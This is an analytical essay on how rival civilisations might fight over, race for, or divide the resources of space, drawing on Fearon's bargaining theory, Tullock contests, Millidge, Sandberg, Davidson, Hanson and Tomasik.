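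A beam weapon would be hard to aim between galaxies. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Astronomers can predict the positions of stars that far ahead, but not those of habitats that change course at random. Sweeping the beam across the whole galaxy would take an enormous amount of energy. As a rough calculation, vaporising rock to a depth of one metre takes about 3 × 10^10 joules per square metre. At 10^35 watts, an attacker would need several billion years to do that across the full face of the Milky Way. With all of a galaxy's starlight, it would need tens of millions of years, and longer if the shields were thicker.

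Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light solve the aiming problem because they can search for targets and steer as they approach. They need no explosives, since the impact alone does huge damage. But they are slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has time to react. Millidge and Wiblin both put the maximum warning at 250,000 years for a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed. A more exact figure is about 278,000 years, because the projectile takes about 2,778,000 years to cover the distance that light covers in 2,500,000.

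The table extends these calculations to shorter distances. Its third column shows how far a target would be from its predicted position if it changed its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker's last view of it, ignoring gravity.

| Distance between rivals | Age of a beam's aiming data on arrival | Target's distance from its predicted position | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
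|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Sun | 17 minutes | 1 km | 55 seconds |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 13 months |
| 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 6.3 billion km | 11,000 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 158 billion km | 278,000 years |

A slight push would protect a habitat from a beam a few hundred kilometres wide fired from another galaxy, but not from a laser elsewhere in its own solar system.

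Millidge points out that defenders need only blind a projectile and knock it slightly off course, because space is so empty that it will then probably hit nothing. This also answers Branwen's point about shattered ice, as long as the defenders act early. A sideways push of about 20 centimetres per second is enough to make an object miss Earth if it comes a year before impact, but an hour before impact the push would have to be nearly two kilometres per second.

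Invasion fleets are the weakest option. To stop at their destination, they have to carry fuel for braking or use magnetic drag, and either would make them visible for thousands of years. They would face a defender with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of light years away. Millidge expects them only late in a war. Small self-replicating probes might land in wrecked regions, build up industry there and attack from inside the galaxy, where delays are much shorter.

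### What a prepared defender has to do

Only a civilisation organised for defence has these advantages. It would have to avoid keeping anything vital near a star, a planet or the black hole at the galaxy's centre. Millidge suggests fuelling billions of habitats with hydrogen taken from stars and having them change orbit at irregular intervals of a few thousand years or less, so that attacking the civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

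The defender would also need sensors spread across the galaxy and far beyond its edge, and lasers to deflect incoming projectiles. Clouds of dust along likely routes could damage projectiles and make them glow. It would have to keep some factories and copies of minds cold and hidden, perhaps for millions of years, in case an attack destroyed the rest. It would want weapons that could survive a first strike and hit back.

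Millidge thinks an attacker could launch trillions of projectiles or more, and that laser defences around a star could stop hundreds or thousands per second. At a thousand per second, one such system would need about 32 years to stop a trillion projectiles. The defender would therefore need a great many systems with overlapping fields of fire, and would need to detect the attack early.

Scattering for safety has drawbacks even if no attack ever comes. Fixed structures around stars use energy more efficiently, and minds can think faster if their parts are close together. A civilisation can't keep these benefits in peacetime and scatter when it sees a threat, because a laser beam arrives without warning. Nor can it easily tell whether its neighbour is arming, since the equipment that sends power between stars could also serve as a weapon. Even if they never fought, peaceful civilisations in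 two galaxies might both give up their best structures because neither could prove it would never fire.

The choice also determines whether Fearon's condition holds. A galaxy full of fixed structures might be defence-dominant because it would be very hard to occupy, but a surprise attack could still destroy most of what was in it. If two rivals each held such a galaxy, the side that struck first could gain a large advantage. Hidden weapons and scattered habitats reduce that advantage, so peace depends on both sides having them and each knowing that the other does.

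### Disputed physics

An anonymous website, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine objections to Millidge's analysis, though it concludes that he is probably right about defence. The most important objection is that all beams spread out, so Millidge's proposed laser, thousands of kilometres wide, is much too small to hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. An infrared laser with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre would have to be about 100 million kilometres wide according to the standard formula, roughly two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The website gives a figure at least a thousand times larger, which does not follow from the formula it uses.

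This would not save a planet. A laser 5,000 kilometres wide would spread its light over a spot nearly 12 million kilometres across, but at Millidge's power, enough would still fall on Earth to destroy it in about a quarter of an hour. An attacker aiming at stars and planets could also schedule every shot long in advance. This answers the website's other objection, that lasers across a galaxy could not coordinate quickly enough during a battle because no signal travels faster than light.

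Other objections weaken the defence. Millidge suggests sheltering behind black holes, but their gravity bends light and could focus the beam on whatever was hiding there. Scattered habitats give off as much heat as concentrated ones, so approaching projectiles could find them. Deflecting a projectile also takes more than a "nudge". The website estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile aside from one light-hour away would take 10^20 joules. However, accelerating that projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10^26 joules, a million times as much, so the defender still needs far less energy than the attacker.

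Millidge's assumption that the two civilisations are equal is harder to defend. A civilisation that started a hundred million years earlier than its rival might control many more galaxies and have energy to waste. Millidge accepts that a young civilisation would be easy to destroy. He also leaves out spying, hacking and attempts to change the defender's values, which might succeed where projectiles fail.

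### Would conquest pay?

Millidge concludes that attacking a prepared galaxy would use more resources than it could gain, so even an agent that wanted only paperclips would do better not to attack. This is less obvious for a very patient agent. Suppose its galaxy could produce energy at a steady rate for ten billion years. If the agent used all the energy from five million of those years on a war, it would lose only 0.05% of the total. If victory brought a second galaxy of equal value, even a 0.1% chance of winning would return more energy on average than the war used.

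The energy needed to attack might therefore not deter an agent with linear goals. A war lasting billions of years, almost no chance of winning, or the damage from the defender's retaliation could. Millidge expects any such war to be extremely long, unlikely to succeed, and lastingly harmful to both sides, but he does not estimate the odds. Retaliation is especially important because the attacker could lose far more to it than the fuel for its projectiles.

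If he is right about the odds, almost any division would be stable. For example, if an attacker had a 5% chance of winning and each side would lose a tenth of the stake, neither A nor B would attack even if it held nothing. A very unequal division would be as safe from attack as a fair one, so claiming territory early would matter more.

### Weapons that destroy without conquering

Defence-dominance is about keeping territory, so it offers less protection against an attacker that does not want any. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* describes a scenario from Torres's longer paper in which a colony of extreme negative utilitarians decides to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. The colony would not need to brake, land or hold what it attacked.

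The most extreme weapon of this kind would be vacuum decay. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a powerful particle accelerator could tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Torres worries that a suicidal group might do this deliberately. Ćirković says the idea is pure speculation and will remain so until physicists have a more complete theory, and he thinks it misleading to write as though the universe were known to be unstable.

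Most rivals would have no use for vacuum decay as a weapon. It would destroy the attacker's own resources along with everyone else's, so it would not raise pf for an agent that wanted to use them. It could still matter a great deal if small groups could trigger it. Every civilisation would then depend on all the others to police their own members, and neither armour nor distance would protect anyone within reach of the blast. Other chain reactions might be more useful. An attacker who could remotely detonate a star or collapse it into a black hole could deny a rival its fuel without destroying their own.

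### One planet or one solar system

Millidge thinks the defender's advantage is much smaller within a galaxy or between neighbouring stars, because defenders get less warning, beams are easier to aim, and projectiles are harder to distinguish from everything else nearby. On a single planet, the advantage may disappear. Branwen notes that a missile submarine near an enemy's capital could complete its attack within half an hour.

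Military writers already disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in the space around Earth. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that attackers do. On land, defenders can hide, fortify their positions and fight close to their supplies. Satellites lack most of these benefits because they are visible and far from their bases. Kleitz therefore thinks the best defence is an immediate counterattack. This could give both sides a reason to strike first, but he does not think it makes war inevitable, since deterrence and arms control can reduce the danger. An essay in *Small Wars Journal* also gives offence the advantage, because the attacker can choose the time and place of the fight.

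A possible war over Taiwan illustrates this argument. *Offensive Defense*, an article in the US military journal *Æther*, finds that China's armed forces would have reason to attack American satellites before an invasion. This would hamper American forces before they could reach the area, making a Chinese victory less costly and more likely, which in Fearon's terms means a higher pf. But the article adds that a military advantage might not serve the Communist Party's wider aims, much as political considerations weighed against striking first in 1914.

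Townsend (2020) expects the balance in orbit to shift towards defence as countries launch more constellations of satellites. An attacker that can destroy 20 satellites at once can blind an army that relies on 20, but will do little harm to one that relies on 2,000. The remedy, similar to Millidge's, is to have many replaceable parts and no vital centre. An article in Aerospace America shows how the opposite belief, that space favours the attacker, could become dangerous. It warns that war in space could be easily triggered and that countries may see an advantage in moving first, and it urges the United States to invest in offensive weapons.

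Rivals from Earth would start with all their people, factories and launch sites on one planet, whose position anyone can predict. They would have to get through this stage before they could benefit from the distances between galaxies. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly place backups of its civilisation in random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years. Such backups would make a first strike less decisive, but it would matter which rival built them first.

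Suppose again that each side wins 70% of the time if it strikes first, and that each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stake by fighting. If only A disperses, and can then win 60% of the time even when B strikes first, peace becomes possible, but only if A gets between 60% and 70% of the stake. B might prefer to launch a preventive attack before A has finished dispersing. If both disperse at the same pace until neither gains an advantage by striking first, an even split becomes stable. Each would need to verify that the other was keeping to the schedule, which inspectors could do far more easily within one solar system than between galaxies.

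## Races to settle space first

Once two rivals can both survive an attack, neither gains much by striking first. Either may still gain a great deal by settling space first, because a settler takes territory that nobody holds yet and may keep it for good without attacking anyone.

Settling first is worth more when the territory would be harder for others to take later. Suppose A reaches every galaxy first, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the stake. If B had an even chance of conquering the galaxies, it could credibly demand at least 40% of the stake, leaving A with at most 60%. A could have demanded 40% even if it had arrived second, so arriving first gains it at most 20%. If B had only the 5% chance of conquest in the earlier example, it could not credibly threaten war, and A could keep everything.

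*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) treats every claim as permanent. A settler able to turn matter into energy could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, so an invader that wanted only those resources would lose more than it gained. Secure holdings therefore make later wars less likely but increase the first-settler advantage, the lasting gain from claiming resources before a rival does.

### What a race would waste

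Economists often model races with a contest named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each rival chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If A spends a and B spends b on a prize worth V, A's expected payoff is

aV/(a + b) − a.

A gains by spending more until one more unit of spending adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when bV/(a + b)² = 1. Two equal rivals spend the same amount, so each spends V/4. Each has an even chance of the prize and expects a net gain of V/2 − V/4 = V/4. Splitting the prize without racing would have given each V/2.

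Neither side can avoid this waste alone, because a side that stops spending gives the prize to the other. In the bargaining model, the race is a conflict in which p, a side's chance of winning, is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.25 of the prize's value. Any division that gives each side between a quarter and three quarters of the prize is better for both than racing.

With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)V/n², so together they spend a share (n − 1)/n of the prize.

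| Equal rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected gain for each | Equal share without a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 33% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

The waste also depends on how much a side improves its odds of winning by outspending its rival. In the basic contest, a side that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of two to one. If spending twice as much gave it odds of four to one, two equal rivals would each spend half the value of the prize, using up all of it between them. If a side had to spend four times as much as its rival to get odds of two to one, each would spend only an eighth.

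V is the difference in value between coming first and coming second, which may be much less than the whole prize. If the winner would get 60% of space and the loser 40%, the rivals are competing for only 20%, and each spends 5%. How much a race would waste therefore depends largely on whether the winner would control nearly everything.

A side can give up more than money to get ahead. It can launch before it has tested its machines properly, or give an AI system control of its factories without the usual safeguards. It can burn fuel and raw materials to gain a little speed. It can also press ahead without taking time to decide what to do with the galaxies. Toby Ord has recommended a "long reflection", in which humanity would work through such questions before committing itself, but a side that stopped to do this alone would fall behind.

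Some of these losses would be worse than in Tullock's contest, where each side uses up only its own resources. A self-replicating machine that went out of control could ruin both sides, so each has less reason to be careful than the two would have if they decided together.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead could become decisive on Earth, in the contest for the Sun's energy, or in the expansion to other stars. Tom Davidson examines the first two possibilities in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He asks whether the leader in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

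When all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all the work people do. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth would keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

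In his simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has grown after t years to

Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where k is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is proportional to its size, so the larger of two separate economies grows faster. The table applies this formula to one economy that starts at 60 and grows at 3% a year, and another that starts at 40 and grows at 2%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
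|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output a few months later, so it must stop applying before then. But a modest lead could become overwhelming if growth kept speeding up for long enough.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that, and Davidson thinks the United States alone could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain.

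No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country that expected its economy to double every year, or even every week, might accept that loss because it would be brief. It could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Rivals can copy what the leader had to invent, buy it and take it apart, or steal the designs. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their inventions abroad. For example, German factories might build robots under instructions from American AI, and those robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading, and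 he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

An alliance might also hesitate to pull away from the others because that would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody pulls away. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure them, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

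### Taking the Sun's energy first

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with a temporary lead could try to take the rest, and Davidson thinks this could leave it with more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources. It might then be able to secure everything beyond the solar system.

He finds it plausible that the contest would be winner-take-all, but leaves the question open. A country with 60% of world output might only be able to take 60% of the new resources, especially if the others realised that it would otherwise dominate them. But it might take far more if moving first brought a large enough advantage. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system, its rivals could later copy all its technology and still not get its resources. *How to make the future better* warns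 that a single company could make its advantage permanent in the same way.

The best argument that a head start could be decisive is that space industry might grow very quickly. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, which is many separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would use power from an initial square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury to launch rock into space, then turn the rock into collectors. The collectors would beam energy back to Mercury to launch more rock.

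Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the captured sunlight would become usable energy and that a tenth of this energy would go into launching material from Mercury. They also assumed that half of the planet's material could be made into collectors and that each batch would take five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years, launching most of the material in the last four.

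By a rough calculation from the same figures, the area of the collectors would triple each year. A rival that started one year late would have a third as much energy as the leader at any given moment. One that started four years late would need about 80 times the leader's original equipment to match the leader. If the leader had begun with equipment worth $1 billion, the rival would need about $80 billion worth and a way to launch it all.

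About six years before completion, the swarm would already capture a thousandth of the Sun's output, roughly two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A side with that much energy might be able to destroy its rival's collectors. It could also shade them by building its own closer to the Sun. If each side kept moving inwards to avoid being shaded, the side whose collectors worked at the highest temperature might win.

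The 31-year estimate for disassembling Mercury is probably too optimistic, because *Eternity in six hours* does not work out how the planet would get rid of the heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all of the Sun's power went to Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant materials melt at about 4,000 K. Mercury would reach its highest workable temperature around two decades into the project, and the rest of the disassembly would take decades to millennia longer.

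Builders might avoid much of this delay by making thinner collectors, which would need less material, or by mining asteroids, which are spread out and cool more easily. The five years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for each batch may also be much too long for advanced robots. Faster construction would make a head start more valuable. If the equipment could double every month, a builder with a one-year lead would have about 4,000 times as much of it as a rival.

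It is less clear how anyone would get such a lead. Self-replicating factories that worked in space would probably work on Earth too, and every side that had them would want to start immediately. If all sides know that a year's delay would be disastrous, none will wait that long. Growth on Earth might also settle the contest before anyone built much in space.

A secret project to settle space would be hard to run with today's technology. Nobody has a factory that can mine an asteroid and copy itself without human help, and the companies and laboratories developing the parts work separately and are short of money. Bringing them together might take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, and other governments would notice. The machines would also have to survive radiation and send power across interplanetary distances.

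A lead in rocket launches could matter sooner. In an interview that Forethought released in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former researcher there, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space, and how the rivals might respond by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. An early start would also bring scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes, and access to material already in space.

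Countries are already competing for the Moon's south pole, which probably has a lot of water ice. According to the Belfer Center's *New space race*, getting there first could bring prestige, operational advantages and influence over who may use the resources later. These advantages are much smaller than control of the Sun's energy, and a country that arrived late could still go elsewhere.

### The race between the stars

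Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the energy needed to begin settling other galaxies. A completed Dyson swarm could launch self-replicating probes towards every galaxy they can reach using six hours of the Sun's output or less. This estimate assumes that the part of each probe that makes copies weighs only 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would need all of the Sun's output for about 750 to 11,000 years.

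Faster probes could reach many more galaxies, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million bright galaxies, compared with 762 million at 80% of light speed and 4.1 billion at 99%.

Sandberg's *Space races* considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and want as much of the universe as possible. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group gets everything by sending identical probes to the same destinations and using its extra energy to make them faster. If the poorer group concentrates on sending faster probes to a few targets, the richer group can do the same.

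A lead in resources is worth less once both groups reach the highest speed that a probe can survive. Dust limits that speed, because hitting a single grain at close to the speed of light can be as destructive as a bomb. Sandberg compares extra probes sent at that speed to lottery tickets, since each is another chance to arrive before the rival or to survive when the rival's probe fails. Either side might then launch probes that it expected to fail.

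On long journeys, a group can arrive sooner by gathering resources nearby before it sets out. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches at 83% of light speed and reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 55% of light speed and would take more than 360 years. But if the rival first settles nearby systems and collects their energy, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to collect for at least seven years, and loses if it collects for more than forty.

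The richer group could have avoided this mistake by claiming those nearby systems itself. Control of the Sun's energy would matter so much because a side that held most of it could send faster probes to both near and distant targets. A rival that ignored the Sun and headed straight for another star would have to launch with far less energy. If its ship relied on lasers at home for propulsion, the side that controlled the Sun could interfere with those lasers.

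### Settlers selected for speed

The sides discussed so far race because they want what they can claim in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition could eventually produce settlers who care mainly about speed. In his model, settlers travel between "oases" such as stars, build up resources at each one and then send out "seeds" to start new colonies. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever lands first.

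Fast settlers can come to dominate the frontier even if most people at the start wanted something other than speed. Suppose two groups travel in steps of 10 light years at half the speed of light, so that each step takes 20 years. One group spends 100 years building a good society at every stop, and the other spends 10 years building only launchers. After 3,000 years, the slower group has advanced 250 light years and the faster one 1,000. Settlers who inherit the faster group's habits will then found nearly all the colonies at the front.

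Hanson shows that competing settlers give up growth for speed until the frontier moves as fast as anyone can sustain. If colonies at the frontier could still multiply, some settlers could give up a little of that growth to move faster, and they would pull ahead. At a stable frontier, therefore, on average only one of the seeds a colony sends out survives to found another colony, and the rest are lost on the way.

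He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take too long to develop. Even those who fall behind mostly try to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. *The Great Filter* also suggests that settlers might send faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys for a chance to be first.

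This selection needs many generations of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that settlers would have little reason to move in short steps. Once a probe is coasting through empty space, reaching a more distant target mainly takes longer, so settlers could launch probes from one solar system directly to millions of galaxies. In the extreme case, only two rounds of settlement would separate the original civilisation from all its descendants, leaving little opportunity for values to shift towards favouring speed.

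Settlers who value other things could also claim territory quickly and develop it later. If they first used their launch energy for something else, they would lose to a group that cared only about speed, but the launches need only a small part of the resources they would eventually control. Sandberg concludes that settling space need not waste a significant share of its resources, except when rivals have reached the speed limit and keep sending probes to improve their chances. Those rivals could use up any amount, which is the same danger as in Tullock's contest.

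Hanson's result also depends on settlers not coordinating. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. If they set rules before they spread out, a faster group might have nothing to gain by breaking away. Without such rules, settlers would coordinate locally but compete on larger scales, as genes and tribes do.

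### Why the rivals could afford to wait

Without rivals, there is little reason to hurry. At Ord's estimated rate of loss, a thousand-year pause would lose only about 4,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. A Tullock race between two equal rivals would waste half of the prize, as much as would be lost by waiting about 2.5 billion years.

Waiting can get a settler to its destination sooner. Sandberg calculates that for a probe travelling a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of roughly one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. A civilisation whose technology is still improving could therefore do better by developing faster probes than by launching the ones it has. Hanson's model similarly implies that, under the conditions he considers, settlers who want their descendants to stay at the front should delay the first departure until growth at home has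 begun to slow.

Agents may also have a reason to wait before using the resources they have claimed, because computing takes less energy in a colder environment and the universe will get much colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a civilisation could perform up to 10^30 times as much computation if it waited for the far future. Waiting does not remove the motive to race, because an agent that plans to use a galaxy in a trillion years still has to stop anyone else from using it up before then.

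Some agents would find even a thousand years too long to wait. People who hope to live in space themselves would lose their whole share if they waited that long. An agent that values each year 1% less than the one before would place almost no value on a prize a thousand years away. Patience makes preventive attacks more likely in Fearon's model, but it makes a race to settle space easier to avoid, because patient rivals lose almost nothing by agreeing to wait.

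### Why a promise to wait is hard to keep

Each side would like to prepare secretly while the other waits. Suppose two equal rivals agree that each will spend at most 1% of the prize on the race. If both comply, each has an even chance of winning and expects 49% of the prize after its spending. If one rival secretly spends 9% while the other keeps to 1%, the one that cheats has a 90% chance of winning and expects 81% of the prize after its spending.

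The threat of a renewed race may deter A from cheating. If B catches A in time and both go back to racing, each expects 25%. A therefore gains by cheating unless B has at least a 57% chance of catching it. A side that thinks its rival cannot watch it closely has a strong reason to cheat, and the rival, knowing this, has a strong reason to cheat too.

B might need a warning very soon after A starts building. If the equipment triples each year, a warning after four years leaves B needing 80 times what A started with. Thin collectors would be hard to see edge-on, and the Sun would hide work on its far side. An asteroid mining company could also have an innocent reason to build solar panels, such as powering its own machines, so inspectors would have to judge what a company intended as well as what it had built.

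Agreeing to wait is also a poor deal for the poorer group unless the groups have settled what happens afterwards. Sandberg expects rational groups to delay until their technology is mature, at which point the richer group wins everything. The poorer group can foresee this, so it may be tempted to launch early and in secret. It has a reason to wait only if it expects a share at the end.

Other groups could break the agreement too. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation may contain religious movements, space enthusiasts, and criminals or oppressed minorities who want to escape. As energy becomes more plentiful, more of these groups could launch their own spacecraft. Nobody could catch a group that left fast enough and with enough of a head start.

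A dominant group that feared such an escape might send its own probes everywhere first. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that would wait quietly and stop anyone else from using the resources. The dominant group might only want to keep the galaxies out of enemy hands, but a rival could not easily tell this from an attempt to take everything, and might launch its own probes in response. The two sides could therefore race to occupy the universe even if both would otherwise have left it empty.

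### Agreeing before the first probes leave

Tomasik suggests that the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before the first self-replicating probes leave. Messages take millions of years to travel between galaxies, so settlers who had already spread out could hardly negotiate or check on one another. Before launch, rivals could bargain quickly and inspect each other's launchers, and none of them would yet hold the resources they were dividing.

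Rival factions could divide space into regions, one for each. This would suit factions with very different ideals, since each could use its galaxies as it liked, but each would still have a reason to send probes across the boundary. If defenders have the advantage over attackers, a faction that cheated and arrived first might be able to keep what it took.

Alternatively, the rivals could agree on one payload to send everywhere. In Tomasik's example of the ecologists and welfarists, every probe might carry instructions to build some wild habitats and some simulations of animals that do not suffer. Neither side could then gain by settling more than its share, because every extra galaxy would follow the same compromise. They could also co-operate on the probes instead of competing to make theirs faster.

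If all the agreed probes carry the same payload, no faction has a reason to send more of them, but one could still gain by launching a probe with a different payload. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates suggest that a single launch would use little of the energy available to anyone who controlled even a small part of the Sun's output. The agreement would therefore have to cover every launcher able to send a probe to another star, including privately owned ones. Monitors on the probes might help after launch (see the section on whether advanced agents could bind themselves to a deal).

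Tomasik adds that the compromise would last only if the agents carrying it out kept their goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very difficult for complex minds that learn and change. Agents in different galaxies could start with identical instructions but slowly develop different values and eventually come into conflict. By then, however, each galaxy's agents would have their own resources, and the distances between galaxies would favour defence.

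A deal also gets harder to reach as a leader emerges. Two equal rivals who don't know which will get ahead can both gain from an even split. Once one rival is almost certain to win, it has little reason to offer an even split, and the other may consider a preventive attack instead. Parrack and Davidson discuss how the prospect of a space race could shape a broad bargain between the United States and China even if the race never happens.

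Existing law settles only part of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon, the planets or any other part of space. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on other worlds, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. But it leaves unclear whether a miner may own the material it removes, and a 2015 American law allows US companies to own what they mine. The treaty has no limit on how much sunlight anyone may collect and no plan for dividing the stars. Any country can withdraw with a year's notice, and the swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario would roughly triple in that time.

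## Indivisible stakes and all-or-nothing values

A stake is indivisible if it cannot be split into shares that each side would value. A treaty dividing the stars would satisfy only rivals willing to accept a share. If no available division is one that both prefer to fighting, two rational rivals may fight even though each knows the other's strength and neither expects power to shift.

A stake can resist division for several reasons that people often confuse. It may be physically impossible to split. Two religions, for example, might each want sole charge of Earth because it is the only planet where humanity began. A stake may also be easy to split but worth much more whole. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to turn all the matter it can get into one happy brain, and values a brain twice as big four times as much. Finally, people may refuse to trade something for anything else. A group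 that believes nobody may create a suffering mind anywhere might regard any deal that let a rival do so in a distant galaxy as a betrayal.

Galaxies are physically easy to divide. The Milky Way has perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars, so billions of owners could each have some. Any obstacle to sharing galaxies would come from what the rivals value.

### Fearon's doubts

Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could in principle lead rational states to war, but he doubts that many stakes are indivisible by nature. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can gain on another. Governments can also pay each other. Princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. If a dispute has only two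 possible outcomes, the sides can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars among their families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Fearon concludes that domestic politics, rather than the nature of the issue, usually rules out a compromise. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. A throne seems indivisible, but two candidates could in principle alternate, year by year or in some other ratio. Fearon supposes that nobody thought of this, and it would have broken so many conventions that it could not have worked within Spain. Nationalism likewise made it harder for leaders to trade territory, although the land was as divisible as before.

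Other political scientists think indivisible stakes matter more. Powell cites Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Goddard, who argues that territory can come to seem indivisible because of how each side justifies its claim. But in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems and concentrates on causes other than indivisibility.

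Rivals over the cosmic future could settle a dispute over Earth by giving the side that gives up Earth a larger share of the galaxies. Suppose both value Earth at 40% of the whole prize and the galaxies at 60%. One side could take Earth and a sixth of the galaxies, and the other could take the remaining five sixths, so that each gets half the total value. If the odds of victory are even and fighting would lose each side a tenth of the prize's value, each will accept anything above 40%. Such a deal therefore fails only if both value Earth at more than 60% of the prize, because the side without Earth would then get less than 40% even if it took every galaxy.

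Compensating the side that gives up the stake is harder when the stake is everything, since neither side has anything else to offer. Two groups could instead take turns guarding a planet that both want to preserve, but they couldn't take turns using fuel that the first group would burn. Taking turns also requires the second group to trust the first to hand over control when its turn ends.

### When half is worth much less than half

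Tomasik's brain-builder values a share x of all resources at x², where having everything is worth 1. Half of the resources is therefore worth only 0.25, while a 50% chance of everything is worth 0.5. The agent would accept a guaranteed share instead of that gamble only if x² were at least 0.5, which requires about 71% of the resources. Two such agents cannot both have 71%. Uneven odds do not help, because if one agent has a 90% chance of winning, it needs about 95% of the resources, and the other needs about 32%.

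These figures leave out the losses from fighting, which can make a split acceptable again if they are large enough. The table shows how large they would have to be, relative to the value of total victory, for two agents with the same values and even odds of winning.

| Value of a share x | Value of half the resources | Share as good as an even chance of everything | Loss to each side that makes an even split as good as war |
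|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 50% | none |
| x^1.5 | 35% | 63% | 15% |
| x² | 25% | 71% | 25% |
| x³ | 12.5% | 79% | 37.5% |
| Only total victory has value | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Two brain-builders would find an even split as good as war if the war had a 50% chance of destroying everything. If the risk were smaller, they would prefer war. A delay of a million years would make almost no difference.

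A brain-builder could still make a deal with a rival that has more modest goals. At even odds, the earlier agent that values a share at its square root would accept a quarter of the resources. That leaves 75%, more than the 71% the brain-builder needs.

Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare. In the forum thread *what resources have increasing marginal utility*, a commenter doubts even the textbook case, a railway network. Each new line adds connections, but eventually new lines go to places nobody wants to visit, and the network gets harder to manage.

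Physics would also limit the value of a bigger brain. A thought that had to travel between galaxies could take millions of years, and the expansion of space will eventually separate most galaxies permanently. Unless the agent could bring the matter together, it would have to build many separate brains. If each brain could be no bigger than a galaxy, half the galaxies would hold half as many brains and be worth half as much to the agent. Its goals would then be linear on the largest scale, and it could accept an even split.

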